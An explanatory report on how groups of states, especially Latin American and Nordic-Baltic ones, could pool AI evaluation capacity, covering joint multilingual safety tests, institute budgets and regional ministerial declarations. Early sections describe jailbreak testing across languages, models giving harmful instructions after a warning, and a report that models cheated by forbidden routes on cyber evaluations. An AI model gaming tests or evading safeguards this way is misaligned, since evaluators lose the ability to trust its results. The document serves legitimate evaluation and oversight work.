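# Shared AI Testing Capacity in Latin America, the Nordic-Baltic Region and Other Groups of States

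## What does a group of states need before it can test AI systems together?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Testers give the system a set of tasks or questions, record what it does, and score it against criteria they set beforehand. Governments run evaluations to learn what a system can do, how it behaves and how it fails. A state that can run such tests and report the results has evaluation capacity. Much of the world's public evaluation capacity is in AI safety institutes, which here means government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, whatever their official names.

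Since 2023, several groups of states have promised to cooperate on overseeing AI. Latin American and Caribbean ministers have held three summits on the subject, and the Nordic and Baltic states launched a joint centre, New Nordics AI, in October 2025. Such cooperation can lead to a discussion forum, an advisory body or an organisation that tests models. Only a testing organisation can tell a minister whether a particular chatbot will help with fraud when asked in Spanish or Latvian.

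### From a question to a published result

In 2025 nine government bodies jointly tested whether the safeguards in language models still work when the user does not write in English. A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work went.

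The testers first built a test set from 699 English prompts in three public collections. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. Each category had a written criterion. For privacy, a reply was acceptable if it did not endorse, enable or encourage the disclosure of private information. The institutes then translated the prompts into nine more languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, using both machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the wording. This gave them over 6,000 new prompts.

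Singapore's institute used Moonshot, a free toolkit, to run the prompts through two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the files needed to run them, so the testers did not have to negotiate access. A third model graded the replies, and staff at the institutes then graded those in the languages they knew. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests independently to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

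Replies in other languages were acceptable slightly less often than replies in English, but every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The grading model was a useful baseline, but subtle cases like these still needed human graders.

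The numbers are only indicative, because they rest on a single run per language and most languages had few human graders. Literal translation also weakened some prompts. A Telugu sentence containing an English name, for example, is a poor test of how Telugu speakers use a chatbot. Because the institutes anonymised the two models in the results, a ministry could not use the figures to choose between them.

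### Kinds of evaluation

The multilingual exercise used a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts used to measure whether a model behaves harmfully. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to measure how well a model performs, such as the software engineering problems in SWE-Bench Pro or the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A good capability score is no evidence of safety, because a model that writes Portuguese well can also write a convincing phishing email in Portuguese.

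In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. They change tactics as they learn what works instead of following a fixed list of tests. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a multilingual red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Red-teamers can find faults that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but their findings are harder to compare across models.

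A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aid a cyberattack. Britain's AI Security Institute found that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level ones. In 2026 the institute compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

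States will find dangerous-capability tests the hardest to share. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A new group of states can download a safety benchmark, but it would have to write its own dangerous-capability tasks or win the trust of an institute that already has some.

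### The six requirements

To get from a question to a result that affects anything, a testing body needs six things.

- A mandate, meaning a standing instruction from government to test AI systems. Without one, testing lasts only as long as a research grant or an official's interest. A legal text alone does little, as Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, observed with a historical case: Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors.
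- Skilled staff. Without them, a body can produce a score but cannot tell whether the score is real. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it takes someone who understands the task to spot that a model reached the answer by a forbidden route.
- Computing power. Without enough of it, a test understates what a model can do. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, researchers varied how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) an AI agent could spend on a task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. Around 8 per cent of the institute's narrow cyber tasks yielded only at 10 million tokens or more. When the researchers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the leading models could reliably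 finish, measured in the time a skilled person would need, rose from about 2 hours to 14.
- Access to models. Without it, testers meet a closed model only after its release, when the public does. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
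- Test sets and methods. Without suitable ones, a body measures how a model behaves in another country's language and under another country's law.
- A route by which results reach decisions. Without one, good findings change nothing. The British institute's directors can address the head of government, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, did in November. Yet the MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her remarks are in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of the May 2026 debate.

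### Why states might pool

Pooling means that several states share one or more of the six requirements instead of each building its own. How much this saves depends on which costs are fixed and which recur in each country. Designing a test, setting up secure computing and hiring senior staff cost much the same whether one country uses the results or ten do. Adapting a test to local language and law costs money in every country, because somebody has to translate the prompts, judge the replies and know, for example, what counts as tax evasion under the local code.

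The multilingual exercise divided its work roughly along this line. Singapore's institute tuned the settings, ran the tests, wrote the grading guide and led the analysis, while the participating institutes supplied the translations and human graders. To coordinate, the institutes had to discuss what "safe" meant, and they added a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted no category. In a later joint test of AI agents, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they also had to agree which parts of the simulated software tools to translate.

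Suppose ten states want the same test. Let F be the fixed cost of building it, v the cost of adapting it to one country, and c the cost of coordinating all ten.

- Ten separate programmes cost 10(F + v).
- One pooled programme costs F + 10v + c.
- Pooling therefore saves 9F − c.

The national cost v does not affect the saving, since every state pays it either way. With F at 5 million dollars, v at 1 million and c at 6 million, separate work costs 60 million and pooled work 21 million. If building the test (F) instead costs 1 million and adapting it (v) costs 5 million per country, separate work still costs 60 million but pooled work costs 57 million. Pooling therefore saves much more on expensive shared machinery than on work that is mostly translation and local judgement.

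The formula treats c as a single sum, although ten governments with different laws and procurement rules may cost far more to coordinate than three. It also assumes that they all want the same test, and it compares pooling with ten complete national programmes, which small states may never build. In the first version of the example, a state would need 6 million dollars to test alone and 2.1 million in the pool, a difference that may determine whether a small state tests anything at all. With a single shared test, however, one design mistake affects all ten countries. Independent reruns, like those by Japan and Australia, guard against part of that risk but add to the cost.

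A smaller member can contribute test tasks as well as money or translations. In the test of AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, along with the simulated tools they needed.

### The International Network

Both joint exercises came out of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the main forum in which governments develop AI tests together. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States, Britain and Singapore led its first joint test, a pilot held just before its opening meeting in San Francisco, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also became coordinator,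 according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is Latin American. France is the only EU country with its own seat, so Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden are represented only through the EU. Iceland and Norway, which are outside the EU, have no seat. The institutes tested in languages their own people knew, so the choice of languages reflected the membership. Neither the multilingual exercise nor the test of AI agents covered Spanish, Portuguese or any Nordic or Baltic language.

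In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points. Evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults, report uncertainty, and consider how a model performs across languages and cultures. The members agree on method, but their political aims differ. The American body takes part partly to promote practices that "reflect American values", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

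The members did not settle what evaluators should do first when money, people and time are short. France's institute has since suggested deciding whose decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where evaluators find something. The Network completed its first full guidance document around its 2026 meeting in Seoul, and wrote it for evaluators outside government as well. States outside the Network can therefore use much of its method, along with public tools such as Moonshot, but they still have to find their own staff, computing power and access to closed models.

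### What an institute costs

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing and tests leading models before release. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, without saying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

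Australia's institute is far smaller. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the first financial year, according to *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's news agency report on a Senate hearing. The institute was still recruiting at the time, and the minister gave it an advisory role with no regulatory powers. Canada's institute falls between the two, with $50 million over five years.

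The same report puts the British budget at A$120 million a year, about sixteen times the Australian average of A$7.5 million. Ten states could match the Australian figure by paying A$750,000 a year each, and the British one by paying A$12 million each. They would need more than money to get early access to closed models. The British institute began evaluating the newest generation of models in October 2026 after working with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

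## What did Latin American and Caribbean ministers agree in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo?

The International Network has no Latin American member, but the region has had its own ministerial process on AI since 2023. Ministers and senior officials have held three summits on the ethics of AI, in Chile, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and CAF (the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean) have backed all three.

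Each summit ended with a declaration. The main institution to result from the summits is the region's Working Group on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Working Group), a forum where government officials coordinate policy between summits. It does not test AI systems.

| Summit | Countries | Decision on the Working Group | Leader afterwards | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, 23–24 October 2023 | 20 | Create it, with a view to an intergovernmental AI council | Chile | None |
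| Montevideo, 3–4 October 2024 | 15 to 20, depending on the source | Consolidate it as a space for permanent dialogue | Uruguay | 2024–2025 |
| Santo Domingo, 25–26 June 2026 | More than 20 | Make it a permanent coordinating body | Dominican Republic | 2026–2027 |

### Santiago

Most of the four-page *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) consists of principles. Ministers endorsed human rights, gender equality, data protection and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's member states adopted in 2021. At the end they took four decisions:

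- to deepen the regional dialogue on how countries develop and use AI;
- to set up a working group "con miras a" (with a view to) forming an intergovernmental AI council for the region;
- to have Chile lead the group and call a meeting in the first half of 2024, with each country naming a focal point, the official who represents it in the group's work;
- to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

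Some summaries make these decisions sound firmer than they were. SPIDER Hub's database entry *Declarations of Santiago* lists two years of technical and financial support among the practical results, although ministers had agreed only to consider requesting it. The entry also describes Chile as the initial leader of the proposed council, but in the Spanish text Chile leads the working group, and the council has no leader, membership, powers or budget. The council's only stated purpose is to strengthen the region's AI capacities.

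The declaration does not list its signatories. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists 20 countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. Chile's investment agency, InvestChile, gives the same total in *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

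Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, led the negotiations. She said on the opening day that the main aim was to form a body that would give the region a common voice on AI (Mediabanco, 2023). The ministers complained in the declaration that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. They wanted to coordinate their positions to make the region more independent in its decisions about AI. A body with that purpose needs officials who can negotiate for their governments, but it does not need engineers or access to models.

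A few passages relate more closely to testing. Ministers recognised that everyone who designs, develops or uses AI, including private companies, has a duty to respect human rights. They treated due diligence and evaluation, carried out under each country's own law, as an ethical minimum, but did not name a public body to check the results. They also called for more evidence and metrics on AI's effects on society, though not on the behaviour of particular models.

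The signatories agreed to take account of two UNESCO tools in their national policies. The readiness assessment examines a country's laws and institutions, and the Ethical Impact Assessment is a method for judging the likely effects of a particular AI project. Neither measures how a language model responds to harmful prompts in Spanish.

The declaration's clearest proposal for pooling resources is about computing power. Ministers called it "conveniente" (advisable) to promote the shared use of infrastructure and computing capacity, but they did not promise to build or pay for any.

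### Montevideo

Ministers met again a year later and dealt mainly with organisation. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), they approved a roadmap listing joint projects in five areas: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, the protection of vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. They also made the summits annual.

The ministers confirmed the Working Group as a permanent forum for dialogue and told it to write its own terms of reference, coordinate work on the roadmap and propose later revisions. They thanked Chile for leading the group and asked Uruguay to take over and settle the procedures that the roadmap required.

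The ministers thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to continue as the group's technical secretariat and to provide technical and financial assistance. Outside money therefore supports the process, and neither the Santiago nor the Montevideo declaration sets a budget, a staffing level or a contribution from each state. By contrast, even Australia's small institute has a fixed budget for several years.

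It is unclear how many countries endorsed the Montevideo declaration, because its text refers only to the countries gathered at the summit. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reports that 20 countries attended and unanimously chose the next host. The page *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists 15: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. The OECD introduces the list with "include", so it may be incomplete.

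Seven of the Santiago signatories are missing from the OECD's list: Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname and Venezuela. The list also includes Curaçao and Panama, which were not among the Santiago signatories. Without an official list of signatories, a missing name could mean that a government refused to sign, did not attend or was left out of the database entry by mistake.

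### How the Working Group operates

The first roadmap, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), contains the best public description of the group's working methods. It sets out a five-step cycle.

1. The participating countries consult one another, through their focal points, and choose projects. They consider whether a project is feasible, whether the timing is right and whether technical assistance is available.
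2. Ministers approve the list at a summit.
3. Subgroups take the projects forward with the countries that are interested. Participants agree a schedule covering the scope of each project, its intermediate milestones and the people involved, with a limit of 12 months unless they agree an exception.
4. Every six months the Working Group reviews progress and revises the roadmap where necessary.
5. The group presents the outcome to the next summit for endorsement.

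National governments lead this cycle, but the first step gives UNESCO and CAF considerable influence. A project is unlikely to be chosen if they have neither experts nor money for it, even if a focal point wants it. One purpose of the roadmap is to guide and prioritise their support. A country that wanted the group to test models would therefore have to persuade the secretariat to hire testers, or find another partner that already had them.

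Each summit's host has so far led the group next, first Chile, then Uruguay, then the Dominican Republic. This spreads the work and the prestige. It also means a new national team takes over each time, while UNESCO and CAF stay on and hold much of the group's experience.

Ministers created the group in October 2023, but the roadmap a year later still left it to define its terms of reference "una vez establecido" (once established). The group does not appear to have published any since, so outsiders cannot tell how it takes decisions, how a country joins or leaves, or whether it can employ anyone. These details would matter a great deal for a testing programme, because early access to a closed model usually depends on an agreement with its developer, and somebody must have the authority to sign it and answer for any leak.

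### What the declarations oblige states to do

SPIDER Hub classes the Santiago declaration as "politically-binding", meaning that governments made a commitment to one another but did not sign a treaty that a court could enforce. The firmest promises are procedural, such as naming a focal point. The signatories also agreed in Santiago to start analysing whether they needed new legal rules on AI, but did not promise to adopt any.

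In Montevideo ministers added a reservation, emphasising "the power of each country to establish its policies according to its interests" in the English version, *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024). The Spanish version uses "potestad" for "power", a word that suggests legal authority. Ministers also cited national priorities and circumstances, domestic rules and international commitments. They balanced the reservation in the same paragraph by recognising the importance of regional and global governance.

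The clause is in the preamble, which explains the governments' reasoning, so it creates no separate legal right. But it shows that the signatories understood the rest of the text to mean that the Working Group cannot make rules for its members. If a shared test showed that a chatbot readily helped with fraud in Spanish, the group could circulate the finding and recommend a response. Each country would still decide for itself whether to withdraw the chatbot, recognise a test run by another country, or require tests before a ministry bought an AI system.

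Under the reservation, several governments could still voluntarily set up a joint testing team, pay for it and agree to act on its results. The International Network's joint tests also rely on voluntary cooperation. The region's ministers have, however, ruled out a regional authority that could impose such an arrangement on an unwilling government.

In practice, binding rules come from national governments. At the opening of the third summit, the Dominican government, which was hosting, said it would adopt a national code of AI ethics by decree within days, as *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (Fernández, 2026) reported. The code was to regulate how the public sector develops, buys and uses AI.

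### Santo Domingo and the missed year

The first summit after Montevideo missed the promised annual schedule. In mid-September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) still gave the dates as 2 and 3 October. The summit took place on 25 and 26 June 2026, almost nine months after those dates and nearly 21 months after Montevideo. It is unclear why the organisers postponed it.

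Ministers approve and renew the group's work at the summits. They had planned the first roadmap for 12 months and labelled it 2024–2025, so the delay left the group without a newly approved programme for the first half of 2026. The half-yearly reviews could continue, but ministers could not endorse the results at a summit.

Annual meetings would be a slow way to share test results even if they took place on time. Open-weight models can match closed ones on narrow cyber tasks within months, and ministers who waited for the next summit could learn of this a year late. A regional testing body would need a faster way to warn governments, perhaps through the focal points.

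The OECD's database entry *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) gives the clearest account of the third summit's outcome. Ministers approved a roadmap for 2026–2027, with the same 12-month horizon and five areas as before, and presented it as a move from planning to implementation. They also made the Working Group a permanent coordination body to monitor the roadmap, update its outputs and work with other regional and international networks. They established annual summits, as they had in Montevideo.

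UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) describes this as strengthening the "regional cooperation architecture". The change was modest for the Working Group. Ministers had already called it a space for permanent dialogue in 2024 and put it in charge of coordinating the roadmap. The new wording gives the group a firmer status and a clearer duty to monitor, which should make it harder for a future government to let it lapse. The new wording does not add a mandate to test AI systems.

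The Dominican Republic took over the presidency of the group for 2026–2027 at the close of the summit, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). More than 20 countries took part, but press reports do not name them all. Ministers also agreed to create a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, which is to bring together technical experts, academics and representatives of international organisations.

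Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, said in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that the agency would judge the new roadmap mainly by how many countries turned their commitments into concrete public policies, rather than by how many documents the process produced. She expects the roadmap to give governments practical tools for designing and evaluating regulation. Counting these policies is a sensible measure for a policy forum, but it assesses a country's rules, and a government could do well on it without ever having tested a model.

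Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay who did not attend, welcomed the focus on disinformation but noticed that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. By sovereignty he meant using knowledge generated by and for the region. In Montevideo, ministers had presented the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty. Sovereignty in this sense would support a regional testing capacity, since a region that relies on foreign institutes for test results also depends on which languages and risks they choose to test. The Montevideo reservation instead protects the authority of each national government.

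### What became of the intergovernmental council

Ministers do not seem to have announced that they were dropping the proposed council, but the later documents do not mention it. The Montevideo declaration states that the Santiago summit created the Working Group, but not that the group was meant to prepare a council. The 2024–2025 roadmap and the OECD's account of the Santo Domingo declaration also omit the proposal.

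*Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago*, a later blog post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, says that efforts were under way to bring a regional AI council into operation. The post offers no evidence for this, and the ministers' own texts don't mention any such efforts, so its claim carries little weight.

The most likely explanation is that the Working Group took the council's place. It now has permanent status, a leader, a secretariat and a ministerial meeting to report to, which is much of what a modest council would have had. Governments may also have preferred a forum to a more formal institution, given how firmly they reserved their own powers in Montevideo, though no public document confirms that motive.

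An intergovernmental council with a founding agreement would have been a better place for a testing team than a forum of national officials. It could have had its own budget, employed specialists and signed contracts with AI developers, all of which a forum would find harder. But nobody had proposed such a team, and ministers in Santiago had not promised the council a budget, specialists or the power to sign contracts. The aim of strengthening regional capacities could have meant no more than training courses.

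### Cartagena, eLAC and two Santiago Declarations

Several other regional agreements address similar subjects. One came from a meeting of ministers and senior officials that Colombia hosted in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, two months before the Montevideo summit. The agreement's Spanish text, from Colombia's ministry for information technology (MinTIC, 2024), lists 17 participants: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay. The participants acknowledged the importance of the Santiago process and its Working Group.

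The Cartagena Declaration is part of the same regional effort but did not come from one of the formal UNESCO summits, as the OECD notes in its entry *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026). Its signatories agreed to exchange knowledge on infrastructure and computing capacity, promote AI in Spanish and Portuguese, support training, and coordinate their positions in international forums. They also committed to using standardised diagnostic tools, probably for assessing countries rather than models, since the commitment appears under the heading of building AI ecosystems.

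Ten countries appear on all three available lists, for Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. They would be natural candidates for a first pooled programme. Spanish is an official language in nine of them, so a single Spanish test set could be a common starting point. The countries would then share most of the translation cost, which the earlier formula counted once per country. Each country would still have to check the prompts against its own law and local usage, and Paraguay and Peru would need further tests for people who speak Guaraní or Quechua.

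The region also has an older digital agenda, eLAC, which covers much more than AI. Its technical secretariat is the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC in English, CEPAL in Spanish). Delegates approved a new two-year version, eLAC2026, in Santiago in November 2024, according to Panamá América's *Aprueban Agenda Digital latinoamericana para 'desarrollar y aprovechar' la IA* (2024). The *Santiago Declaration* (2024) of the Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean records the approval and deals with internet access, digital trade, cybersecurity and public services as well as AI.

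The region has two recent Santiago Declarations, which also share a name in Spanish, as CEPAL's *Declaración de Santiago* shows. The October 2023 declaration concerns AI ethics, is backed by UNESCO and CAF, and created the Working Group. The November 2024 one concerns digital policy in general and adopted eLAC2026. SPIDER Hub's entry mixes the AI declaration with one from the 1998 Summit of the Americas. The name "Montevideo Declaration" is also ambiguous, because the ministers in Santiago drew on an AI declaration from Montevideo dated March 2023, more than a year before their own summit in Montevideo.

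Ministers in Montevideo told the Working Group's focal points to coordinate with eLAC and with Red GEALC, a network of the region's digital-government authorities. The same country has sometimes led two of these bodies at once. Uruguay was chairing eLAC, a post it held from 2022 to 2024, when it took over the Working Group. The Dominican Republic now leads the Working Group and, according to Zol FM's *República Dominicana asumirá liderazgo regional en gobierno digital en 2026*, is also president of Red GEALC in 2026. Shared leadership can prevent duplicated work, but it may also make the same few officials responsible for several regional programmes.

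In November 2026 the wider Ibero-American community launched an AI alliance at a ministerial meeting in Madrid. Its aims include responsible AI and stronger digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from it, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026), and the others went ahead without them. Paraguay is one of the ten countries on all three earlier lists of signatories, so a government that signed past declarations may not join the next project.

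## What have the ministerial roadmaps produced, and does any of it test AI systems?

Ministers have approved two roadmaps for the Working Group to carry out, one in Montevideo and one in Santo Domingo. Under the first, the group was to deliver eleven products by late 2025. The second adds a group of disinformation specialists, a guide for responding to incidents, and work on data. None of these is a test of an AI system, although several could help a future testing body.

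### The eleven products of 2024–2025

Most products in the first roadmap are studies, guides or training. The table follows the English text, *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024).

| Product | Promised output | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Governance models | Map of AI rules in the region | Laws and supervisory arrangements |
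| 1.2 Regulatory methodology | Method, help in applying it, annual reports | How governments write AI rules and supervise compliance |
| 1.3 Disinformation | Working subgroup | False content amplified by AI, especially in elections |
| 2.1 AI literacy | Skills framework | What the public knows |
| 2.2 AI for leaders | Series of workshops | What senior officials know |
| 3.1 Women in AI | Forum and practical guide | Gender in digital policy |
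| 3.2 Racism and discrimination | Regional study | Bias in AI used for public security |
| 4.1 Disasters and environment | Practical guide | Useful applications of AI |
| 4.2 Environmental risks | Study | Water, electricity and emissions |
| 5.1 High-performance computing | Study | Demand, and ways to share and finance capacity |
| 5.2 Data for training algorithms | Guidelines | National data policies |

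The study of racism and discrimination (3.2) comes closest to examining AI systems, but ministers did not specify its method. Researchers could test a police force's facial recognition software by running it on photographs of people from different ethnic groups and comparing the error rates, or they could review existing research and interview officials instead.

Every product except the data guidelines was due within 12 months, by October 2025. It is unclear how many the group finished. In Santo Domingo, ministers credited the first roadmap with progress in developing "regional instruments" for AI governance, according to the OECD's entry *Santo Domingo Declaration*. The entry does not name the instruments or give publication dates. Finished versions of the regulatory methodology, the gender guide and the computing study are hard to find under their original names, as is any record of the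 disinformation subgroup's work. They may have been published under other titles or shared only with governments.

The roadmap's publicity rules partly explain the uncertainty. Countries were to post their national AI policies and projects on UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a public website. For the eleven regional products, ministers set only a general aim of promoting them and half-yearly reviews inside the Working Group. Without a public list of finished products, outsiders cannot tell whether a product is late or abandoned.

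Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a project at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, keeps a database of AI regulation across Latin America and the Caribbean, which had reached version 3.1 by 2026. This database is close to the map of AI rules that ministers wanted (1.1), and governments can use it whether or not the official map exists.

### A method for writing and supervising AI rules

The regulatory methodology (1.2) is the product closest to oversight, because it was meant to cover how governments supervise compliance as well as how they draft rules. UNESCO and CAF were to help any country that asked to apply it.

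In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Maia Levy Daniel (2025) reviewed the region's AI bills and found most of them vague. Many gave no clear definition of AI or left the executive to decide when and how the rules would apply. Peru passed the region's first AI law in 2023, but it contains no concrete measures for reaching its goals. A Costa Rican bill, drafted entirely by ChatGPT, called for periodic audits of algorithms without explaining how to carry them out. She considered Brazil's bill, which the Senate had passed after three years of discussion, much more developed, with a detailed procedure for assessing an algorithm's impact.

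A good methodology would make the drafters of a bill like Costa Rica's decide which systems need an audit, who performs it, what the auditor may demand from the supplier, and what happens when a system fails. Those choices would meet two of the six requirements for a testing body, a mandate and a route by which results reach decisions, but the country would still need an auditor. A law can require a test of every chatbot that a ministry buys, but if nobody in the country can run the test, officials will accept the supplier's own figures.

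A shared methodology would also make pooling easier. If ten countries agreed on common audit questions and a common reporting format for a type of product, a regional team could design one test and adapt it to each country's law and language, instead of designing ten. But ministers did not promise that countries would adopt the methodology, and they reserved each government's right to set its own policy.

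The same product included annual reports on how countries were using UNESCO's two assessment tools. These are the roadmap's only regular regional reports on "assessment", and they cover countries' progress with the tools, not the performance of AI systems.

### How UNESCO's two assessments work

The readiness assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment both put into practice UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2021). The readiness assessment dates from 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. UNESCO published the Ethical Impact Assessment also in 2023.

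The readiness assessment is about a country. It normally proceeds as follows.

1. The government agrees to take part and names a lead ministry, which works with UNESCO and a national team of officials and outside experts.
2. Researchers fill in a long questionnaire on five dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Their evidence includes statutes, official statistics, surveys and international indices.
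3. The team discusses the findings with companies, academics and civil society groups.
4. UNESCO publishes a country report with recommendations, which the government may accept or ignore.

Chile was among the first countries to complete an assessment. It covered matters such as research capacity, the government's AI policy and data protection, where the main law then dated from 1999. In May 2024 the government updated its AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and UNESCO presented both as following the assessment's recommendations. This is a good outcome for a policy tool, because a ministry learned where its laws were weak and acted within about a year.

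The researchers did not need to prompt a language model for the assessment. Their answers about statutes, universities and broadband would have been the same even if every Chilean ministry had switched to a more dangerous chatbot. The assessment can show that a country has no agency able to supervise AI, but it cannot show that a particular model gives pensioners the wrong advice.

The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single AI project. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. The team responsible for the project answers the questions, with outside help where necessary. The first questions cover the system's purpose, the people it will affect, and whether a simpler tool would do the job. Later questions cover the principles in the Recommendation, including safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and accountability. For each principle,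 the team describes the procedures in place and the possible benefits and harms.

The evidence consists of design documents, information about the training data, consultations with affected people and any existing test results. The outcome is a written record of risks and safeguards, which an agency can publish and use to change the project or cancel the purchase.

Suppose a social security ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. The impact assessment might show that applicants who speak Quechua could receive worse answers, and the ministry might plan to have staff check difficult cases. To find out how much worse the answers are, somebody has to ask the chatbot the same questions in Spanish and Quechua and grade the replies. The assessment can prompt officials to request that test and gives them a place to record the result. If the supplier has no results and the ministry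 has no testers, officials can only record what they expect.

The two tools are therefore most useful before and after a test. A readiness assessment helps a government decide which body should do the testing. An impact assessment identifies the harms worth testing for in a given project and helps officials decide how to act on the findings. Countries that have used both would be better partners in a shared programme because they would already have questions to investigate.

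### The study of computing demand

In the roadmap, ministers called high-performance computing vital to the region's research and to developing its own AI. The study they ordered (5.1) was to estimate current and future demand, list existing regional initiatives, and look at how countries could share computing centres and pay for them.

CAF had already started similar work. In September 2023 it agreed with the Multilateral Cooperation Center for Development Finance, which funds the preparation of infrastructure projects, to carry out studies for a network of AI computing centres, beginning with Chile and the Dominican Republic (CAF, 2023). CAF's tender, *Prefeasibility and Project Design Study for High Performance Computing Centers*, was for consultants who could provide detailed market studies. CAF published the terms on 15 July 2024, eleven weeks before the Montevideo summit, according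 to its *Informe de aclaratoria* (2024).

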